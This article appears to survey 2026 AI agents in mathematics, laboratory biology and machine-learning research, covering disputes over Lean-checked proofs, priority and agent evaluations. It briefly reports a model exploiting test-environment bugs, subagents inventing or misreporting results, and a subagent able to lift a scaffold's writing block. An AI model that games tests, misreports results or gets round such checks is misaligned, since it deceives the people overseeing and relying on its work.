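The rumour that started OpenAI's effort concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent nearly a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. On 15 August they found a proof that a fluid without viscosity can blow up under a smooth force, and by 22 August they had verified it in Lean. They wanted to rewrite it before publishing, because Buckmaster considered the first model-written version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. When he learned of OpenAI's work, they published in a hurry, about 12 hours before OpenAI did.

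Buckmaster posted a statement with the results. By his account, OpenAI offered to let him publish its Navier–Stokes result as sole author, but Bubeck wanted to keep Alpöge out because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster says that he threatened to tell the press, and that the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Scientific American reports that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

Where the fleet's ideas came from matters more for judging it. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had access to these sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. The company thought it unlikely that de-identified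 data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but could not rule this out.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Its Euler proof, unlike the pair's, uses no external force, and OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. The idea of using a force was also available without a leak, since statements C and D allow one and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method. But a model can pick up a useful hint in training and still produce a different proof. Only OpenAI has the records that might settle the matter. OpenAI has recognised that Buckmaster and Alpöge solved the forced Euler problem first.

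Choosing a problem that is hard but within reach is a large part of a mathematician's skill, and in this case a rumour helped OpenAI choose. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company started after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Willison compares this to computer security, where the rumour of a bug can be enough for agents to find it.

### What Lean checks

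Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement is the one they intended. For example, if the Lean version of statement C had left out the condition that the force must be smooth, the theorem would have been trivial, and Lean would still have accepted the proof. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so people have less to check.

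It is also easy to assume that Lean has checked the paper that accompanies a proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, explain why this can be wrong. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1.$$

The model was supposed to translate the user's argument into Lean. The argument relied on the factorisation $p(x)=(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which can't be right because it gives $-1$ at $x=0$, where $p$ is 1. The model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof that Lean accepted. The theorem was true, but the user's argument for it was still wrong.

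Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof. One lemma in the paper concerns the solution $N^{-1}F$ of a simpler equation with a given function $F$. The paper and the Lean code bound its first $m$ derivatives as follows:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The difference comes from splitting $F$ into waves of frequency $k$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the solution adds $m$ powers of $|k|$, and solving the equation adds one more, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. In two dimensions, the sum of these terms over all frequencies converges. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, which gives $|k|^{-4}$, and that sum also converges.

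This mismatch looks harmless for the theorem, because a smooth function has derivatives of every order. Another mismatch is more serious. Where the paper bounds the pressure, the Lean code proves a different estimate by a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, because Lean has checked a different text. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

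They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. The result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, so a careful reader can still compare one paper with its code. The examples in their article are more useful than this proof.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is original either. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate. Finding the solutions used about $2,000 worth of tokens at the public prices of an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American, experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said that the problems had seen no progress for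 at least a decade.

### Where the proof stands now

Two days after the announcement, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Institute had not accepted it. However, the code has been public from the start. Bastounis and colleagues, who examined parts of it closely in October, accept that the theorem is correct but question what this implies for the paper. There is good reason to believe that statement C is true, but less reason to rely on every lemma in OpenAI's written proof.

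The Clay Institute could not have given a final verdict yet. *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, in Dagens PS, explains that under the institute's rules a solution must appear in a suitable journal, withstand at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance among mathematicians. The rules don't mention work done with AI, though only people can receive the prize money. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

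Newer results have partly overtaken OpenAI's. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof that a viscous fluid can blow up with no external force. If it is correct, statement A is false and the objection about a loophole no longer applies. Tao (2026) describes the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on that day's results. The pair used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao considers the strategy broadly clear but thinks the paper still needs to be written properly.

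This newer proof depends on a numerical certificate that the pair had not yet released in late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Nobody outside the team had checked the proof by then, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He describes it as joint work with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper, and outsiders checked it within about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed a statement certifying both the proof and the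 wording of the theorem. Volunteers had first converted the proof to a form that could not run malicious code, then run several independent proof checkers on it, some written in other programming languages.

These precautions are useful for any proof agents produce. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in its test environment, and an agent under similar pressure might find one in a proof checker. Getting a false proof past several independently written checkers would be much harder.

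### Hundreds of problems at once

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a broader test in which it gave an internal model about 4,000 problems. It sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By comparison, the Navier–Stokes groups spent days on one problem.

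If each family counted as one solved problem, the model would have solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have left out solutions it didn't consider significant, and some of the published results are only partial solutions.

The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists both, but cautions that mathematicians had not confirmed them when it was published.

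Many of the manuscripts had no complete Lean proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that an OpenAI representative said about half of the results had been released without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations.

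OpenAI's own initial audit found problems in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but it may have missed others. A mathematician may spend weeks on an unverified proof before finding a wrong sign on page 40, so checking three hundred or more unverified results would take experts a long time. OpenAI had faced the same difficulty in February, when it tried ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

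OpenAI also disclosed little about how people directed the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing they used. OpenAI gave figures for the computing and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but it did not publish the prompts. A prompt could contain only the problem, or it could suggest a method that an expert thought promising, and solving the problem without such a suggestion would be quite a different achievement from solving it with one.

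### Whether this is open-ended research

The Navier–Stokes run was open-ended in that no program could have determined on the second day whether a half-finished argument was worth continuing. The agents had to invent intermediate results, judge which approaches were promising, and abandon others. This was more than the search against a score used in Autoresearch, because a proof can be almost finished and still be worthless.

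The other parts of open-ended research were missing. Fefferman had set the question and the standard of success a quarter-century earlier, so the agents never had to decide what evidence would be enough. People also helped them change course by moving them between problems and carrying ideas from one group to another. By contrast, the agent that studied personas for Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what a good answer would look like, and it had no proof checker to catch its mistakes.

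The agents used about 170 billion tokens on the other problems, and OpenAI announced no solution to another Millennium problem. These failures are weak evidence of what fleets can't do, because OpenAI took the agents off these problems after a few days at most. Alpöge and Claude have since solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

Alpöge's proof is another example of people and models sharing the work. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps and, in his words, "far outpaced me". He admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. Others soon compressed the proof's 17 million lines of code to 300,000 and then to 76,000, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* The shorter proof is easier to study,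 but somebody still has to work out why it succeeds.

Mathematicians often value a proof for the ideas in it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that most of them already believed the Riemann hypothesis and hoped that a proof would contain methods they could use elsewhere. Tao orders the November results by how well people have understood them so far, with the Euler proof first and the Riemann proof last. A proof checker can't measure how well people understand a proof or choose the next question. Defector's writer worries that mathematicians will think of fewer good conjectures if they no longer struggle with the old ones.

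It is also unclear how far these abilities extend beyond mathematics. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in an unsuccessful attempt to construct a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is about a 300th of what the agents used on Navier–Stokes, so it was a weak test of a fleet. But more tokens would not remove the main obstacle, which is that several theories of gravity can be mathematically consistent and only an experiment can decide between them.

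## Laboratory science with agents and human experimenters

Like the researcher who wanted a theory of gravity, biologists have no program that can check their ideas the way Lean checks a proof. A proposed drug can fit everything in the literature and still do nothing, so somebody has to grow cells and test the drug on them. In 2026, Google, the startup FutureHouse and Anthropic each published results from laboratory experiments that people ran to test ideas from AI agents.

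### Co-Scientist and leukaemia drugs

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist takes a scientific question and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) explains that the system directs many subagents, which propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then try again. The designers call the ranking stage an "idea tournament" because the system argues both sides when comparing hypotheses. No experiment takes place at this stage, so the top hypothesis is only the one that did best in the model's own arguments.

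In one test, Google's researchers chose acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and asked the system which existing drugs might work against it. According to *Eye on AI*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, 30 experts then assessed the system's hypotheses and its list of drugs. After the experts picked the most promising hypotheses, the team tested five drugs in the laboratory, and three were active against the disease.

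Three successes out of five drugs give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for the success rate. It is also unclear how much the agents contributed. The experts may have removed bad proposals that the agents had ranked highly, or they may have agreed with the agents throughout and added little. To find out, Google would have to test some of the drugs that the experts turned down. And many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish never help a patient.

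### Robin and a disease of the eye

FutureHouse published its paper on the agent system Robin on the same day as Google's. In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) classes both systems as teams of agents that criticise each other's proposals under expert oversight. Robin also covers a later stage of the work, interpreting experimental results and revising its hypotheses.

FutureHouse tested Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin started from a general query about the causes of the disease and arrived at experiments on drugs that might increase phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow and digest debris. Experts judged which of its hypotheses were most feasible. A drug that Robin had identified increased phagocytosis in the laboratory, which confirms the predicted effect on cells but doesn't show that the drug preserves patients' sight.

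People also had to fill some gaps in Robin's work. AACR notes that Robin could not yet write experimental protocols precise enough to carry out, and that Finch, the subagent that analyses data, needed very carefully worded prompts from specialists.

FutureHouse estimates that Robin cut the time needed to prepare for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two, making preparation more than 150 times as fast. The effect on a whole project is much smaller. If the experiments take another 400 hours, the total falls from about 700 hours to 402, so the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. An agent that prepared instantly would barely improve on this.

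### An enzyme search by 950 agents

Anthropic's agents searched raw genetic data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and have many uses in biotechnology. The company's biologists chose this target. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they thought agents could help. Ordinary software sorts genetic sequences by features that biologists specify in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to specify. An expert reading the sequences can notice them, but the databases hold billions of sequences.

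The biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes, narrowed these to about 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote detailed reports on the 20 they considered most promising. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that they used about 210 million tokens. That is about 1,000 tokens per enzyme, so the agents can't have studied most of them closely and presumably used ordinary programs for much of the sorting.

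One agent examining the DNA next to a reverse transcriptase gene noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats. It counted them, measured the gaps, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The pattern resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The agent then filed a report for people to review. The reverse transcriptase gene, the repeats and a partner gene of unknown function make up a system that Anthropic calls ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. ART occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

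Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* describes two ways Anthropic's scientists checked the find. They first examined data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that one such virus produces during an infection, and found that the repeats produce many short RNA molecules. They then inserted the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and found short RNAs again.

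The repeats are therefore active, but nobody has shown whether the enzyme works, whether it uses these RNAs, or what the system does for the virus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding preliminary and said it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. The experiments so far support a much smaller claim, and other scientists had not reviewed the paper when Anthropic released it.

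Part of the finding was also known already. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described an enzyme of this kind in a giant virus, along with the non-coding DNA beside it. The agents' contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with the partner gene, and propose that the three parts form a family of systems.

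Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This may be accurate about the 21 hours, but the direction was well informed. Yoon and colleagues note in their introduction that bacterial reverse transcriptases often sit beside a partner gene and DNA that codes for RNA, which is roughly the arrangement the agents found. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Experts who know where discoveries are likely can rule out most of the unpromising places to look with a short instruction.

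### The Copenhagen group's claim

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same system. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had also been sharing its research with Claude. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Mestre says he had put drafts of his dissertation, analyses and descriptions of these systems into his private Claude account. He calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

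Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He offers two explanations. Information about his research may have reached the model through training, or the search may have relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second more plausible.

A third possibility is that Claude and the Copenhagen group found the same thing independently. This happens often in science, and Amodei said a team at Stanford had also described a comparable but distinct system. Anyone could read the 2021 paper, and more groups were likely to look at the DNA around these enzymes eventually.

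Anthropic's best evidence for an independent discovery is the transcripts of the agents' work. Yoon and colleagues say these show Claude finding the repeats by reading the DNA itself, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. That makes it unlikely that the agent simply recalled Mestre's conclusion. But, as with OpenAI's proof, a hint from training could still have made the model slightly more likely to look there or to consider those repeats worth reporting.

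A better test would be to rerun the search several times with a model whose training ended before Mestre first entered his findings. If that model reported the repeats about as often, the training explanation would be much weaker. Anthropic could also search its training data, although it could easily miss a paraphrase in a colleague's draft. Outsiders can do neither, and they were in the same position when Buckmaster asked OpenAI about his Codex sessions.

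The dispute is about both who found the repeats first and whether Claude found them independently. If it did, the search is evidence of what agents can do, even if Mestre found the repeats first. If his findings reached the model, Anthropic's experiments are just as sound, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can make discoveries. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving these tools unpublished results.

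### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind argues that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. In minutes, an agent can propose a genetic change that might reverse the ageing of cells, but someone still has to make the change, wait for the cells to grow and measure the result. As agents produce more hypotheses, it becomes more important to choose well which ones to test in the laboratory.

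Suppose that agents produce 1,000 hypotheses, 10 of which are true, and a laboratory can test 20. If it picks them at random, it finds 0.2 true hypotheses on average and has an 18% chance of finding any. Now let a ranking give every hypothesis a score. For false hypotheses, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For true ones, the mean is $d$. The chance that a true hypothesis scores higher than a false one is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The laboratory tests everything above a threshold $t$, which it sets so that

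$$990\,[1-\Phi(t)]+10\,[1-\Phi(t-d)]=20.$$

The second term is the expected number of true hypotheses among the 20. The table compares a random choice with a weak ranking ($d=1$) and a strong one ($d=2$). The last column assumes that the agents produce ten times as many hypotheses and that 1% of them are true, as before.

| Ranking | Chance that a true hypothesis outranks a false one | True hypotheses in 20 tests, from 1,000 | True hypotheses in 20 tests, from 10,000 |
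|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 76% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Strong | 92% | 4.4 | 12.3 |

With 1,000 hypotheses, a laboratory using the weak ranking would need almost 130 tests to find as many true ones as it would find in 20 tests with the strong ranking. Switching to the better ranking would help it more than having ten times as many hypotheses.

Real tests also produce errors. If a test misses 20% of true hypotheses and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, then with a pool of 1,000, about 45% of the confirmed results would be false under the weak ranking and about 18% under the strong ranking.

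The last column is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the additional hypotheses are as varied and as good as the first thousand, but copies of a model tend to repeat themselves. It also assumes that false hypotheses rarely get very high scores. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Co-Scientist, warns that one hallucinated claim on page 10 of an output can invalidate all of it. If the ranking agents miss such claims, a larger pool may mostly add false hypotheses with very high scores.

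More laboratory capacity would relieve the bottleneck directly. Google DeepMind and others are investing in automated laboratories, but these are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks a good student does almost instinctively. Running the 20 tests in batches and using the early results to revise the ranking would be a cheaper improvement. Robin's cycle of experiment and revision is designed for this.

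### How well agents rank hypotheses

There is little direct evidence on ranking, and the best-known example comes from Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the first was the team's own, that some superbugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Google told Penadés that the system had not seen his work.

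Including the right explanation in the list of five is more impressive than ranking it first, since a random order would have put it first one time in five. But someone who already knows the answer may describe a problem in a way that points towards it, by mentioning the facts that turned out to matter and leaving out the dead ends. This is also a single case that the developer chose to publicise.

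Gary Peltz of Stanford University didn't know the answer when he compared his own choices with Co-Scientist's. He was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and picked two from his reading and decades of experience. Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also promoted regeneration. This is a fairer comparison, but a tiny one. If two of the five drugs were going to work whoever picked them, the chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is

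$$\binom{3}{2}\Big/\binom{5}{2}=\frac{3}{10}.$$

The enzyme search's shortlist of 20 contained at least one lead worth testing, but we don't know how many equally good ones the agents discarded among the other 3,480.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports on a larger number of laboratory tests. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins for 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. These rates may not carry over to hypotheses, because the models were designing for a stated purpose rather than explaining something unknown. At a success rate of 20%, a laboratory that could run 20 tests would have a 99% chance of finding at least one working design, but on the worst targets all 20 would probably fail.

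An agent that could tell the two situations apart beforehand would save a lot of laboratory time. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, gives a confidence level for each part of a prediction, but the company says nobody has worked out how to do the same for more open-ended scientific reasoning. Researchers could measure how good a ranking of hypotheses is by testing a random sample of the low-ranked ones, but most of those tests would fail, and few laboratories have time for experiments they expect to fail.

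## Expert grading of agents on unpublished research questions

Agents that do machine-learning research can run their own experiments and produce a finished paper within days. Judging the paper is harder, because a reader who is new to the question may need a long time to tell whether the agents tested the right ideas. Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked people who had just spent months on the same questions to judge the papers.

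### How a shadow evaluation works

In a shadow evaluation, agents receive the central question of a paper that isn't public yet and write their own paper answering it. The researchers who wrote the original then grade the agents' paper as they would a conference submission. The original findings are neither online nor in the model's training data, so the agents can't look them up.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers under submission to NeurIPS 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. One was the study of personas, with authors at the UK AI Security Institute. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Each paper's authors wrote the question, helped decide how much computing it needed, and graded the answer.

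Each run used a small fleet of agents, led by an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4.8 that could start subagents, search the web, rent graphics processors and keep a research log. The orchestrator had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for processors, and a time limit of 120 hours, which the researchers later extended to 144. It could check how much of each was left at any time. The researchers used OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and added no guidance specific to either question.

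### From six ideas to a negative result

TabPFN is a type of model called a prior-fitted network (PFN). A PFN reads a set of labelled rows, such as patients with a known diagnosis, and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the predictions can get worse without warning.

The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when this happens. The alarm had no access to the correct labels of the new rows. It had to ignore harmless changes, such as a column in different units, and use something particular to PFNs. The brief listed several such features and said that an alarm that didn't use them would waste information. That was a fairly strong hint about where to look, although Kirgis and colleagues say the authors gave no hints about promising paths.

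The agent considered six approaches and had rejected them all within 14 hours. The signals it tried included the model's attention to the labelled rows and its gradients during prediction. The agent had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it changed the goal and set out to argue that no such detector could exist.

The agent pursued the new goal competently. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. When a test on a second tabular model seemed to reverse its main finding, it checked the statistics and found the reversal was a mistake. It revised the draft through ten rounds of AI review, each ending in a "weak reject". It declared the work finished with 3.5 hours left, used the extension for another revision, and handed in the paper with 59% of its model budget unspent.

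The paper claims that no alarm can detect a change in how labels depend on inputs if the inputs themselves look the same as before. This is true, but it follows from a short argument. Let $R$ be the labelled rows, $X$ the new rows without their labels, and $A(R,X)$ the alarm. If the new inputs have the same distribution as before, so does the pair $(R,X)$, and therefore

$$P(A\text{ goes off}\mid\text{labels changed})=P(A\text{ goes off}\mid\text{labels unchanged}).$$

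This holds for any model, so experiments on TabPFN add nothing to it.

The other main claim is that when the inputs do change, signals from inside the model work no better than methods that can be used with any model. The agent's evidence was that a handful of these signals had failed. Viet Nguyen, the original paper's lead author, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, though he added that in his experience those signals don't work. So the agent was apparently right to drop them, but wrong to conclude that no others would work either.

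The paper also proposed an alarm that uses only the model's predictions. It beat two established methods on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, its AUROC (where guessing scores 0.5) fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the paper didn't compare it with the two methods on those changes. Nguyen recognised the alarm as either an existing method or part of another one. The brief had also required something particular to PFNs, which the alarm didn't use.

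### What the graders thought

Nguyen gave the paper a 1 out of 6 (strong reject). David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave the personas paper a 2 (reject).

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

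Africa could see no principle behind the agent's choice of five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and he could not see what the method was for. The agent had changed the model's weights to shift its behaviour, but in the agent's own comparison this worked no better than adjusting the model's internal activations with the same capacity. Africa did think one result was significant. Fine-tuning a model to imitate only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, contrary to what he expected from earlier work.

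Both graders were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and thought the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The presentation was poor. Both papers ran to a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them unread because its limit is nine. The personas paper had 16 references, compared with 52 in the original, and no plots of its results in the main text.

Before the runs, 12 collaborators gave Kirgis and colleagues their predictions, with a median estimate of a 30% chance that a paper would get at least a weak accept. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one bug in OpenClaw.

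The agents were also fairly honest. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the orchestrator, which had been told to check their work, caught the problem each time. A search of the logs and code found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. One agent saved an access token in its code repository, which is a security risk.

### Five ways the research went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the rejections to five faults: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems with the design, failure to backtrack, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift.

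The agents' poor judgement appeared early. They tested their best ideas on small data sets that they had written, selected or altered themselves, then dropped the ideas when the results were weak. Since they began with the most ambitious idea and worked down, they ended with the least interesting one. Weak tests can easily eliminate good ideas. Suppose three of six ideas are good, and a quick test has only a 30% chance of detecting each. The agent then has a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) of discarding all three. If the test detects a good idea 80% of the time, that chance drops below 1%.

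Early success could harm a project as much as early failure. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours the first method had produced some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two. It had hoped to show that traits carry over to behaviour it hadn't trained, but an early test found no such effect. It then spent much of its compute confirming this in larger models. A fair test against a rival method later overturned the paper's main claim as well.

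By that stage the agents needed a new way to frame the question or a better experiment, but they usually made a smaller claim instead. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or couldn't let go of a first idea. Kirgis and colleagues cite a similar failure to learn from experience in a test where leading models kept notes on a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts.

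OpenClaw let the agents restart the project with a subagent whose empty context held no record of the failed approaches. They rarely did this, although they constantly used subagents for other work. They did revise small decisions, rerunning experiments and adding checks when a reviewer complained.

The agents also spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have learned from human writing how much a person can do in an hour, and don't take into account that they could revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon.

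Instruction drift explains the long papers, and probably also why one agent never used a paid review. The short exploration may have another cause. The scaffold blocked the agents from writing a paper in the first 48 hours, but one of their own subagents could lift the block by declaring that they had explored enough.

The five faults overlap. An agent that settles on an idea too soon, can't think of a better one and doesn't go back has arguably made one mistake, but it appears on the list as three. Missing a page limit is a different sort of problem, and an ordinary program could prevent it.

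People's interventions during the runs barely changed the result. The agents had listed what they would do with more time, so the extra 24 hours fairly tested whether time was the obstacle. The personas agent used nine of those hours to try a new method on three processors, and the method failed. Africa complained that the prose was dense and heavily hedged even after the rewrite for readability.

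### Reviews that named the flaws

The agents received plenty of criticism. A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed it on a NeurIPS form, and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

The subagent's last reviews contained most of the graders' main objections. Africa thought the traits looked hand-picked, and the subagent had called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected that the paper drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed signals, and the subagent had pointed out that six hand-designed statistics could not establish that conclusion. But the subagent listed these objections among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats until they could describe the paper as honest.

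Both agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools. It recommended acceptance for early drafts, and they cited this in their final reports, although every other reviewer had been much harsher.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a gap between generating research and judging it. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, and agents might improve quickly. The results don't establish that they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record. The subagent was also too generous, since it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. A better test would be to have it also review the two original papers, mixed in with the agents' papers and with the authors' names removed.

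Even a reliable reviewer might not have been enough. The TabPFN agent had at least ten chances to learn that its paper was inadequate, but an agent could know this without knowing what to try next.

### A second attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol

To find out whether OpenClaw was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They used the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. If the agent stopped with time and money left, a program had another copy of the model review the draft, then restarted the agent with that review.

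This time the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money moving from one hypothesis to another and began larger experiments only when the budget was nearly gone. A few hundred dollars remained for writing. The draft had badly formatted figures, no appendices and, in the researchers' view, no new contribution.

This run went better in some ways. The agent recorded its hypotheses in advance, reported a negative result honestly, and found a data set with a real change in it, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from Nguyen for this run, so this assessment is their own.

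With the new scaffold, the agent no longer stopped early but ran out of money instead. This is some evidence that OpenClaw isn't the only cause of poor budgeting. It is weaker evidence about the other faults, because an agent with no money left can't run the experiments its reviewers demand.

### Objections to the study

Two questions are too few to show how often agents succeed. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of failing on both. Statistically, two failures can't rule out any success rate below about 78%. The case for taking the result seriously therefore rests on the logs and reviews, which show how the agents failed. The questions also came from ambitious empirical papers, and agents might do better on routine extensions of existing work.

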